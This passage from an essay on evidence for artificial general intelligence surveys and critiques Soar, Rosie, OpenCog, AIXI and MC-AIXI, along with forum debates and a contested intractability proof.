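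Rosie also applied what it had learned in one task to others. In the 2016 tests, concepts from earlier games reduced the instruction that later games required, and chunking reduced the time Rosie took to process instructions and play. For the 2019 paper, Kirk and Laird counted the words a teacher needed when earlier lessons helped, interfered or were irrelevant. Rosie could still work out the right meaning when task descriptions varied.

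| Test | What people supplied | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Early puzzles | States, operators and a goal for each puzzle | Searched for a solution and stored results as rules |
| TacAir-Soar | Rules for flying, tactics and communication (over 8,000 by 2022) | Flew missions and adapted to events and new orders |
| Rosie | Language processing, basic actions and concepts, then a description of each game in English | Built its own representation of the rules and used it to play |

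The same agent learned more than 60 games without a programmer rewriting it for each one, which is much better evidence of breadth than GPS ever produced. Somebody could object, with some justification, that the instructor did the same job in English as the programmers who wrote task environments for GPS, since the games were small and the instructor specified them fully. But people also learn games by hearing the rules, and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent.

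Rosie's more serious weakness was its dependence on a teacher. Laird reports that it did not get very far without close human guidance and could not learn new abstract concepts or operators on its own. It also understood only restricted English.

### Other architectures

Soar is one of many cognitive architectures. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) gathered information on over 900 practical projects, including psychology experiments, puzzles, video games, robots and language processing. The 2018 version of their survey covers 84 architectures, 49 of them still under active development.

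The architectures are hard to rank from this record because their developers chose different tasks and measured different things. One team may report how closely its model matches human response times, while another reports that its robot delivered a parcel. Even if two architectures attempted the same task, one team might have written far more of the necessary knowledge by hand. A fair comparison would need to use tasks that neither team had picked and hold the amount of hand-written knowledge constant, or at least count it.

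The other best-known architecture is ACT-R, which John Anderson developed mainly to model human thinking in laboratory tasks. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that how long ACT-R takes to retrieve a fact depends on the fact's activation level, so researchers can compare its predicted delays with people's actual delays.

In 2012, Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo presented Spaun, a simulated brain with 2.5 million neurons. It performs eight laboratory tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and remembering lists, and writes its answers with a simulated arm. The same model does all eight without modification, but its designers knew the tasks in advance.

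### Adding a language model

Soar agents lack a large store of common-sense knowledge and can't understand unrestricted English. Language models can help with both, and several recent projects have added them to classical architectures. (This is different from building memory and planning around a language model, where the model makes most of the decisions.)

*CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that recommends products or other items. When the agent reaches an impasse because its rules are insufficient for a decision, it sends a description of the impasse to a language model. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule, so the agent doesn't need to consult the model again in similar cases.

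This is a sensible use of Soar's design, but it weakens one advantage of chunking. Chunking can ordinarily work out a rule's conditions because Soar records every fact its reasoning used. A language model's answer comes without such a record, so it is harder to tell when the answer will apply again. The agent may also store a wrong answer as a rule.

Other projects use language models to reduce the work of writing rules. *NL2GenSym* (2025) converts plain English into Soar rules and uses the water jug problem as its case study. *NL2CA* (2025) derives rules from people's descriptions of their own experience and examines the resulting agents in driving simulations. Writing rules by hand was much of the work of building systems like TacAir-Soar, so automating it could matter a good deal. But the water jug problem was already one of Soar's puzzles in the 1980s, and a current language model can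 probably solve it without Soar. An ablation without Soar would test whether the architecture contributes anything.

Researchers have also combined ACT-R with language models. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who gave the language model Llama-2 13B written traces of ACT-R's decision-making. They tested whether a simple classifier could predict ACT-R's expert decisions from the model's internal representations, and tried training the model on those decisions. Here knowledge passes from the architecture to the network, the reverse of *CogRec*.

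For robots, *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a Soar agent with a language model that translates between English and the agent's symbols and supplies common-sense knowledge. Little had been done to integrate the model with that agent, but in 2023 James Kirk, Laird and colleagues had reported that a Soar agent could learn household tasks, such as tidying a kitchen, by getting several suggestions from a language model and checking them against its own situation and abilities. It completed 77–94% of the tasks without human oversight, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its choices. This addresses Rosie's dependence on a teacher more directly than the puzzle experiments do. However, the language model's training text already contained much about tidying kitchens, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that are new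 to both the agent and the model.

### What "tested" has meant

For many of these architectures, a successful test means a good fit to human data. One Soar model takes the Remote Associates Test, in which the task is to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "swiss", "cake" and "cottage". Laird reports that the model accounts for 98% of the variation in how difficult people find the problems (an R² of 0.98). That is impressive as psychology, but a model can match people closely on one task and be unable to do anything else. A machine might also have general intelligence without making human mistakes, so close imitation isn't necessary either.

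Other tests measured usefulness. TacAir-Soar did well by that standard because it gave military trainees realistic simulated pilots to fly with, and its users had no reason to care whether it could also do unrelated tasks such as sudoku.

Breadth is the relevant standard for AGI, and the evidence for Soar is weakest there. In 2022 Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities, nine of them from a list Newell had used in 1990. He gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two (a sense of self and common-sense knowledge) a "no". He rated Soar higher than Newell had on language and operating in a social community. He rated it lower on learning, partly because he applied a stricter standard.

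Laird then questioned his own scores. A "yes" often meant that agents had shown a capability on some tasks, and he admitted that researchers tend to treat this as proof that the capability will work on all tasks. He thought many of the capabilities would rate at most "partial" by a harsher standard. After 40 years of work on Soar, he still felt that something essential was missing, above all an agent's ability to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become competent across a wide range of tasks without heavy human supervision.

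## OpenCog: assembling general intelligence from narrow parts

Soar runs every task through one decision procedure, whereas OpenCog, an open-source project that Ben Goertzel and others began in the late 2000s, combines methods that different branches of AI developed for different jobs. The forum commenter was defending OpenCog, so it is the best test of the idea that someone could assemble general intelligence from existing components.

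Goertzel did a lot to popularise the term AGI, which he used as the title of a 2005 book of research papers. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he and his colleagues later found that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. OpenCog is software that partly implements CogPrime, Goertzel's design for a complete thinking machine. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) summarises the design, which takes up more than 1,000 pages in full.

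### The parts

The design centres on the AtomSpace, a memory that the other parts share. It stores knowledge as a network of nodes, which stand for things and concepts, and links between them. A link can join more than two nodes. It can also point to another link, which lets the network hold statements about statements. In one of Goertzel's examples, a link records that he is incompetent and another limits this to the context of golf. Nodes and links also carry numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true and its current importance.

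Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, draws conclusions from these statements and calculates the uncertainty of each conclusion from that of its premises. PLN can therefore use a label that an image recogniser gives with only 80% confidence. Using such uncertain labels was one of the problems in step 2 of the inference.

MOSES searches for short programs that do a given job well. It scores candidates on performance and simplicity, then uses what the good ones have in common to generate new ones. DeSTIN is a hierarchical deep-learning system that processes raw images and other sensory input.

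Attention allocation determines what the system works on. Each item in the AtomSpace holds some artificial currency, and when an item becomes important, it passes some of that currency to associated items. One currency governs how much processing time an item gets, and another governs whether it stays in memory.

| Part | Job | Difficulty when working alone | Planned help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLN | Reasons from uncertain statements | Too many possible chains of inference | Attention values, patterns in earlier inferences, MOSES |
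| MOSES | Finds programs that do a job | The number of possible programs grows very rapidly with their length | PLN draws analogies with earlier problems |
| Attention allocation | Directs time and memory | Follows simple associations | Other parts work out which items are useful together |
| DeSTIN | Finds patterns in sensory input | Has no access to goals or language | Links to concepts in the AtomSpace |

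### How a problem moves between parts

Goertzel illustrates the design with a robot in a preschool that wants to know whether a new playmate, Bob, will become a regular visitor. The robot would go about it like this:

1. PLN starts from the conclusion "Bob is a regular visitor" and works backwards. It lists the combinations of rules and stored facts that might establish the conclusion, and estimates each one's chance of success from earlier inferences.
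2. None of them looks promising, because the robot knows too little about Bob. PLN is stuck.
3. PLN lists the people who became regular visitors and those who didn't, and gives MOSES the job of finding a program that tells the two groups apart.
4. MOSES might find that older men in ties tend not to come back. The system translates this program into a logical rule and puts it in the AtomSpace.
5. Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, so the rule doesn't quite apply. PLN reasons that a tuxedo is a similar kind of formal dress and concludes that Bob probably won't become a regular.

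MOSES could not have handled the tuxedo in step 5 by itself, and PLN had no rule to extend until MOSES found one. But the example is hypothetical and leaves out a good deal of work. The robot must already have recognised ties on earlier visitors and stored them as facts about those people. It must also have selected clothing, from everything it had stored about them, as the input for MOSES.

The working demonstrations were much simpler. In 2007 and 2008 a variant of OpenCog controlled virtual dogs, which learned new behaviours by imitation and reward, responded to commands in English, and remembered what they found when exploring. Goertzel admits they were not close to real dogs in intelligence. In 2009 and 2010 the team connected OpenCog to Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a way he describes as extremely simplistic.

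By 2012 the team was working on agents in a game world inspired by Minecraft. They wanted an agent to watch another character build steps to reach a high object, then work out that it could do the same elsewhere, or build a ladder if it had no material for steps. That would have been a good test of transfer. Goertzel points out that a specialised program could easily build the steps, so the result would be interesting only if general learning methods produced it with little feedback from a teacher.

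Some of the components also had practical uses. Researchers combined PLN with a language parser to generate biological hypotheses from medical abstracts, and used MOSES to analyse biological data. These uses support step 1 of the inference, that the components work separately.

### Cognitive synergy

In 2014 Goertzel coined the term "core AGI hypothesis" for an idea he and others had discussed for years. As *Generative AI vs. AGI* states it, the hypothesis is that creating and studying intelligences with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. Most researchers who attend the AGI conferences have worked under some version of it.

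The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing systems are prototypes of general intelligence. If Goertzel is right, improving a narrow system does not gradually make it general, a view Bar-Hillel and Mitchell shared. He could still build from narrow parts because he thought what was missing was the way they fitted together.

He called this ingredient cognitive synergy. In *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2011) hypothesize that advanced AGI may be founded on feedback between processes that handle different types of memory and help each other. When one process gets stuck, it converts the problem into a form that another can work on. Goertzel compares the processes to organs, which evolved together, whereas AI researchers developed their algorithms separately and tuned them for different tasks.

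Cognitive synergy is mainly a proposal for dealing with combinatorial explosion. Suppose PLN has 20 possible steps at each stage of an argument and needs six stages to reach a conclusion. There are 64 million possible chains (20 to the power of 6), and checking a thousand per second would take almost 18 hours. If the other parts can narrow the options to three at each stage, there are 729 chains and the search takes less than a second.

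But if the other parts are crude and can only narrow the options to 15, PLN faces over 11 million chains and needs about three hours, which is still too slow for a robot talking to Bob. Most of the benefit comes only when the other parts narrow the options well, so a system with poor or missing connections may show very little of what the finished version could do. Goertzel accepts this, writing that without synergies the mechanisms will "succumb to combinatorial explosions" and that his team had so far observed synergies only in simple cases.

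### Whether a partly built system can count as evidence

This gives Goertzel a reply to people who complain that OpenCog has only solved toy problems. If the design needs all its parts, we should not expect half of it to be half as intelligent. Weak results from an incomplete system are no reason to think the existing parts are useless.

The reply is reasonable, but someone who uses synergy to excuse poor results can't also present the early demonstrations as progress. A partly built system would show little whether the design was right or a dead end, so weak results are hardly evidence against the design. The virtual dogs are hardly evidence for it either, since a dead-end design could probably have produced them too.

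The hypothesis would become untestable if its supporters blamed every failure on whatever was still missing, since a design of more than 1,000 pages will always have something missing. A rigorous test of partial progress would make this easier to avoid, but Goertzel doubted that anyone could devise one that would convince sceptics and that a specialised system couldn't game. He thought his team could manage without one because they understood their own approach.

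However, researchers can test synergy without finishing the whole machine, through an ordinary ablation that needs only two of the parts. They could give PLN and MOSES increasingly large problems, first separately and then connected, with the same total computing time. If the synergy is real, the connected pair's advantage should grow with the size of the problems. If the advantage stays small, or disappears on problems the team didn't choose, that would be evidence against the design.

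Goertzel also lists tasks for a robot preschool that would make good tests if somebody fixed the conditions in advance. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Cassio is in the room, then moves it to a blue box after Cassio leaves. When Cassio comes back to fetch the ball, the robot has to go to the red box, where Cassio will look. A team could quite easily write a program just for this task, so the robot would have to do it and many others without changes to its software.

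### The argument on the forum

The forum commenter was more confident than Goertzel. They thought CogPrime was essentially correct, with no significant known unknowns left, although they wanted to replace PLN with a different kind of probabilistic reasoning. Goertzel's own account leaves plenty of unknowns. He lists 14 main claims on which the design rests and says that most of them have only informal arguments behind them. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all 14 were true would be about 23%. This is only a rough guide, because several of the claims are only that a method is one good option, and the design could survive if that method were replaced.

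Another participant asked where the AI was if the components and the design existed. The commenter answered that all the pieces of Bitcoin had been available in 1999, but Bitcoin took another ten years to appear.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks available parts always get assembled quickly. Bitcoin used older techniques, such as digital signatures and proof of work, in which a computer shows that it has done a large amount of computation. But each technique had a precise specification, so a competent reader could work out on paper what the combination would do. Bitcoin's inventor published a nine-page description in October 2008 and had the network running by January 2009. By contrast, nobody can predict on paper what PLN and MOSES will do together in a preschool. Bitcoin's novelty was also in how it combined the parts, so the missing piece in 1999 was the design itself.

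A participant then objected that people had been predicting human-level AI for 50 or 60 years and had always been wrong, and asked why this time was different. The commenter replied that AGI as a discipline was only 10 to 15 years old and that AI researchers had spent most of the earlier decades on the components, so it was no surprise that nobody had integrated them.

GPS and Soar count against this, because researchers had been trying to build general programs for decades before this discussion. The failed predictions are a good reason to start with a low probability, and the commenter's answer does little to raise it.

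Finally, the commenter asked what was missing from Goertzel's design. The sceptic hadn't read it but guessed that it lacked a prototype, and the next reply was that anyone who had a prototype wouldn't need a few years to implement it. Goddard's rocket shows that this is too strong as a general rule. But the reply does expose a weakness in the claim, because the commenter had components and a plan for combining them, and neither is a working early version of the whole.

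Someone on the same forum tried to avoid this difficulty by arguing that OpenCog was technically an AGI already, because MOSES searches the space of possible programs and so would find one for any goal with enough time. But with 20 possible symbols, there are about 10³⁹ (20³⁰) programs that are 30 symbols long, and checking a billion per second would take more than 10²² years. MOSES doesn't check them all blindly, so its speed depends on how well its search is guided. Goertzel defines general intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments "using limited resources", so a system that needed unlimited time wouldn't meet his own definition.

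### Thórisson on hand-built systems

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, doubted that anyone could build general intelligence by hand from modules. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), he calls this approach "constructionist". He had used it himself for a decade.

One of Thórisson's examples is a system that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children by combining vision, speech and gesture. Another is an artificial radio host that learned to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses when talking to people. Some of his team's systems had more than 80 modules. He rightly describes them as successful integrations.

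He complained that these systems could not become general. The programmers decided what each module did, what form of data it accepted, and how it could communicate with the others, so a module couldn't change its role when the system met a new kind of task. The radio host could learn better timing because its designers had included modules for learning it, but nothing it learned could reorganise the rest of the system. Removing a single module broke these systems. He also thought that attention and learning have to operate across a whole system, and that large modules with fixed connections don't allow this.

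Thórisson's evidence comes mostly from two of his own projects, which he acknowledges is a small sample. But it shows that a team can combine the components (step 2 of the inference) and still have a narrow system, so a successful combination is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seems.

OpenCog partly avoids his criticism. Its parts share the AtomSpace, and Goertzel wanted their inner workings to be closely connected, so that they would exchange more than finished results. He also expected the system to eventually improve its own procedures. But people had to design the connections first, and he admits that DeSTIN had not yet been closely integrated with the rest. He writes that building such a hybrid is "'just' a matter of software engineering", but also that testing it "may lead to many surprises", which makes the work research as well as engineering.

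Thórisson's remedy was for systems to generate their own code and organise their own architecture. In 2009 this was mainly a proposal, so there was much more evidence for his criticism of hand-built systems than for his alternative.

Even researchers who favoured architectures like OpenCog recognised part of the problem. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Goertzel co-wrote, lists 12 requirements for a general architecture, beginning with the ability to take on new tasks without reprogramming. It repeats a warning that an architecture which meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the others without losing the ones it already meets. A list of the requirements a system has met can therefore make it look closer to completion than it is.

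### Fodor on relevance

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a different reason for doubting that modules could add up to general intelligence. In 1983 he argued that modules are fast because each uses only a limited stock of information. In a well-known optical illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, because your visual system doesn't use what you just learned.

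General judgement can't work this way, because anything a person knows may be relevant. Suppose the robot is still reasoning about Bob. It might matter that a bus route has closed, if Bob came by bus, or that his daughter has moved to another town. Neither fact is about preschools or visitors. A fixed module for selecting relevant facts would have to recognise these connections before the reasoning began, which requires much of the general judgement the module was supposed to make possible.

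The AtomSpace helps, because any process can in principle use any item in it. But the system still has to choose which items to consider. Attention allocation favours items whose associations have been useful in the past, and the bus route may never have been connected with Bob before. PLN could work out the connection from the right facts, but they might be among millions of others.

A defender of OpenCog could reply that people don't consider everything they know either. They often miss relevant facts, so a machine only needs to be about as good as they are at picking them out. I think this is a good answer to Fodor, whose argument is much stronger against perfect selection than against rough selection.

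The defender would then need to show that attention allocation is good enough when the system knows a great deal. A virtual dog in a small world can't show this, because it has so few facts to choose from that nearly any method will work. SHRDLU had the same advantage in its small world of blocks.

### What happened to the roadmap

Under its 2011 roadmap, OpenCog would pass through a series of developmental stages and reach "full-on human level AGI" between 2019 and 2021. In a forum discussion, one developer put the chance of meeting this goal at about 12%. Another developer thought the work was unlikely to take more than 20 years with adequate funding.

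The project missed the target. Somebody who gave it a 12% chance would have expected this and had little reason to give up on the design. The forum commenter's much shorter forecast did badly.

In January 2019 Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, published a post on the project's status. He compared AGI research to astronomy, where an amateur can do something with binoculars but important discoveries need equipment like the Hubble telescope. A member of an AGI mailing list responded with a blunter account of what had gone wrong:

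- DeSTIN and MOSES never ran on hardware powerful enough to get beyond toy problems.
- The language component relied on rules. It was brittle, had trouble with ambiguous sentences, and couldn't learn effectively from ordinary text.
- The AtomSpace ran poorly across multiple computers, and the team never integrated it with the other parts.
- There was no large store of knowledge.
- Investors and developers lost interest.

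Vepstas replied that the two of them seemed to be "on the same wavelength", agreeing with the general picture, though perhaps not with every detail. Goertzel thought the account exaggerated the importance of hardware and underrated what better algorithms could do.

His reply has some support, since faster computers do little to overcome combinatorial explosion. More hardware would help much only if the parts were already good at narrowing one another's options, and the team had seen this only in simple cases. OpenCog also has no record of improving with more computing power the way neural networks did, though it never had comparable resources.

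Nobody completed CogPrime, so the project doesn't show whether the full design would have worked. It got through much of step 1 and stalled at step 2. The remaining work included learning language from experience and connecting perception to reasoning, both of which were still research problems.

### Hyperon

Goertzel and his colleagues have since redesigned the software as OpenCog Hyperon. It has a new programming language, MeTTa, and a version of the AtomSpace that can run across many machines, which addresses one of the old system's main faults. *Generative AI vs. AGI* considers giving Hyperon a neural component similar to a language model, as one way to include such models in a broader architecture. This component could supply much of the everyday knowledge and fluent English that OpenCog lacked.

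Hyperon's developers released an early test version in 2024, and most of the work they had published by 2025 was on the system's language, storage and speed. This work improves the tools for building an AGI, which is useful, but Hyperon does not appear to have a published record of learning unfamiliar tasks comparable even to that of Soar's agent Rosie.

A language model would also make future results harder to interpret. If a Hyperon agent containing a language model did well on a wide range of tasks, the model might account for nearly all of that performance. The developers would need to test the same model alone, with the same amount of computation, before they could attribute any difference to cognitive synergy.

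## AIXI approximations: a fully general method on very small games

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter started from a definition of the finished system, whereas OpenCog's developers started from existing parts and tried to join them. In 2000 he described AIXI, an agent meant to learn and act well in any environment that a computer could simulate, without anyone adapting it to the task. No computer can run AIXI, but in 2009 a team that included Hutter presented an approximation that ran on an ordinary workstation and learned several small games.

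### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that responds to the agent's actions. The agent receives observations and a numerical reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Their formula gives each agent a score:

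Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its score.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
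- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits but makes the next number 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

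The formula does separate breadth from skill. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, which could only play chess, below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions brought a reward after which observations. The table helps a little nearly everywhere. (François Chollet's rival definition is about how efficiently a system learns new skills.)

But the weights also favour toy problems. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. Two agents that did equally well in tiny environments would have almost identical scores, even if one did much better in complicated ones. The measure also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates it from a sample of environments.

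### What AIXI would do

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It would choose each action like this:

1. Consider every possible program, and keep those that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits.
3. Use the weighted programs to predict what would follow from every possible plan, up to some number of steps ahead.
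4. Take the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, observe the result and start again.

Step 1 is impossible in general. There are infinitely many programs, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever finish. Even with the list of surviving programs, step 3 would take far too long.

AIXI is also optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward across the weighted set of environments, though another agent may do better in any single one. Some stronger claims about its optimality turned out to be wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a choice of starting weights that makes the agent almost certain it will never get reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. The agent may then never try anything else, and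 so never find out that this belief is false. Deliberate exploration can reduce the problem.

### How the approximation works

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaces both impossible parts of AIXI. Its agent, MC-AIXI, uses context-tree weighting to predict the next observation and reward, and Monte Carlo tree search to pick the action.

Context-tree weighting converts the agent's history into bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Suppose the last two bits were 01, and earlier in the history 01 was followed by 1 three times and by 0 once. The estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is (3 + ½) ÷ (4 + 1), or 70%. The added ½ and 1 keep the agent from becoming certain after a few observations.

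The agent doesn't know in advance how many recent bits matter, and the answer may depend on what those bits are. Each way of dividing up the recent past is a different model, represented by a tree. There are 458,330 such trees of depth up to five and about 210 billion of depth up to six. Context-tree weighting replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of all these trees. It averages their predictions, giving more weight to smaller trees, and needs to update only one path through a single large tree for each new bit.

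The agent then uses the predictions to imagine what might happen:

1. Starting from the present, it follows actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a point the search hasn't covered, it adds that point to the search tree.
3. From there it picks random actions until it reaches the limit of its planning, while the context tree supplies imaginary observations and rewards.
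4. It adds the total reward to the running averages along the path.

After a few hundred or a few thousand simulations, the agent takes the action with the best average.

### Results on nine small problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems without giving it the rules. In tic-tac-toe, it played an opponent that moved at random and had to learn from penalties not to play in an occupied square.

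Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards, in which each player can only pass or bet. The opponent's strategy limited the agent to an average gain of 1/18 of a chip per round (about 0.056), and the agent reached this limit to within rounding.

| Problem | Experience for near-optimal play | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 actions | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
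| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 actions | 5,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 actions | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker | 5 million actions | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

A player makes at most five legal moves in a game of tic-tac-toe, so 500,000 moves would be enough for 100,000 games. A child needs far fewer games to learn, but is also told the rules. Kuhn poker probably took so long to learn because luck in the deal makes small differences between strategies hard to detect.

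The largest problem was a version of Pac-Man in a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and search. But it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knew the best possible score, so there is no figure for how close the agent came to optimal play.

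This is better evidence of generality than GPS provided. Nobody wrote operators or ranked differences for each game, and the same learning method handled all nine. But people decided what the agent could perceive. In Pac-Man it received ready-made signals for nearby walls, visible ghosts and the smell of food, so it never had to find a ghost in an image. For each game, the researchers also chose how much history the agent used and how far ahead it looked. The agent learned each game separately, so the tests don't show transfer between games.

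The team also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that only compared the average results of each possible next action. This version scored 0.59 per move at tic-tac-toe, compared with 0.60 for the tree search, and did equally well at Kuhn poker. It failed badly on only one problem, in which the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. Veness and colleagues suggest that their modest problems depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. U-Tree, an older learning program without AIXI's theoretical guarantees, also did well on most of the problems it was tested on, so success on them is only weak evidence for AIXI.

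### A weak but real AGI?

A participant in an online forum argued that MC-AIXI was a terrible but genuine AGI, so building a powerful one was a matter of further engineering. They didn't expect MC-AIXI itself to become superintelligent, and thought it might take years or decades to build an agent that could write an essay. But they thought AIXI had settled what intelligence is. They compared the situation to early quantum mechanics, which led to everyday technologies in less than a century.

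Another participant replied that any problem can be divided into a part already solved and "the rest", and that this doesn't help if the rest contains the whole difficulty. A third offered a parody in which someone writes a program that loops through every possible brain until it reaches a dead person's, then claims that resurrecting the dead is only a matter of making the loop efficient.

The parody is slightly unfair because the loop has no way to identify the right brain, whereas a predictor can check its guesses against the next observation. One defender similarly argued that AIXI turns the vague problem of general intelligence into sequence prediction, where researchers can measure progress. This argument looks stronger now because language models are sequence predictors too. They don't use context-tree weighting, though, so their success supports the choice of problem more than MC-AIXI's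 solution.

The defenders said the predictor only had to use computing time and training data efficiently. These two requirements grow very differently in AIXI and its approximation.

AIXI needs little data but too much computing time. Veness and colleagues give a proof that if the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, the expected sum of squared errors in an ideal predictor's probabilities is at most about 0.69 × K. For a 1,000-bit environment, the expected total stays below 700 however long the agent runs. To limit the computing time, Hutter also designed a version that tries only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. But the number of programs still explodes as the length limit rises, as it does in a blind search through MOSES's programs. An agent that tried a billion programs per second would need 40 trillion years to choose a single action,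 even if it tried only the programs that are 100 bits long, or about 12 characters of text.

MC-AIXI is fast, but it may need an enormous amount of data. Its trees branch on recent bits in order, so if the next bit depends on one bit 30 places back, a tree may have to learn separately about each of the roughly 537 million combinations of the 29 bits in between. The longest context in the experiments was about 96 bits, or 12 pixels at eight bits per pixel, while a small greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels has 56,448 bits. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. Faster computers would let it do more planning, but a robot would still need time to gather the experience.

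So the sceptics were right about the word "efficient". The approximation avoids AIXI's impossible computation by using a much weaker predictor, and running it on more computers can't bring it up to AIXI's performance. The predictor isn't a prototype of general intelligence, because its method doesn't carry over to camera images or ordinary language. Monte Carlo tree search has a better claim to be one, since it also works with stronger predictors. Deep-learning agents later learned Atari games from the screen image, using neural networks in place of context trees.

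The defenders were right that the amount of computation AIXI requires doesn't make AGI impossible. Human brains achieve general intelligence without examining every program, so some feasible method exists, but that doesn't tell us how close MC-AIXI is to it. Researchers are still developing other agents based on the theory. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes one that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the whole environment.

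### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that using learning to create systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. This means the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys".

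Their argument gives an imaginary engineer generous conditions. She can draw examples of situations and the ways people behave in them, and has to find a program below a certain length that behaves appropriately in new situations. The program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin, and her method only has to succeed some of the time. van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. The proof goes roughly as follows:

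1. Assume there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which consists of examples with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true.
3. Treat each example as a situation and its answer as the behaviour, and run the fast method on them.
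4. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats guessing, a perfect short program exists. If repeated attempts fail, there probably isn't one.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But that problem is intractable, given a standard assumption in complexity theory, so the fast method can't exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the mistake in step 3. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, but a method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists already knew.

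Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the proof refers to people, so it would also imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable. Neural networks have done this well since 2012, partly because their design suited natural images. A suitable design might likewise make human behaviour easier to learn.

Somebody might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are practically impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small. People usually do long calculations on paper, and if the training data included the intermediate steps, learning could become much easier.

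Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that human behaviour can be learned with a reasonable amount of computation, and he doesn't claim that it does. Nobody has described human behaviour precisely enough to prove the matter either way. Even a correct proof would only show how the computation required grows as problems get larger, which wouldn't by itself establish how much a human-level machine would need. It also might not apply to a machine that had general intelligence without behaving much like a person.

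The result about arbitrary sources is a stronger reason to doubt that AIXI can be made efficient in every environment. An environment could show the agent a stream of encrypted numbers and reward it for predicting the next one. The program that generates the stream could be short, just a standard cipher and a 256-bit key. AIXI would soon predict the numbers correctly, because it considers every key. If the cipher is secure, no agent with a realistic amount of computing time can do the same. An efficient version of AIXI would have to give up on environments like this one and rely on assumptions about which environments it is likely to face.

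## Game-playing agents and world models

MC-AIXI learned its games by trial and error, and other researchers have taken that approach much further with neural networks. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. The policy starts out roughly random, and training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. A reward may come long after the move that earned it, so most methods also learn to estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward likely to follow.

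People who cite game-playing agents as progress towards general intelligence often run together three claims:

- One algorithm can learn many games if it starts afresh on each.
- One trained network can play many games.
- One agent can learn a new game quickly because of what it learned on others.

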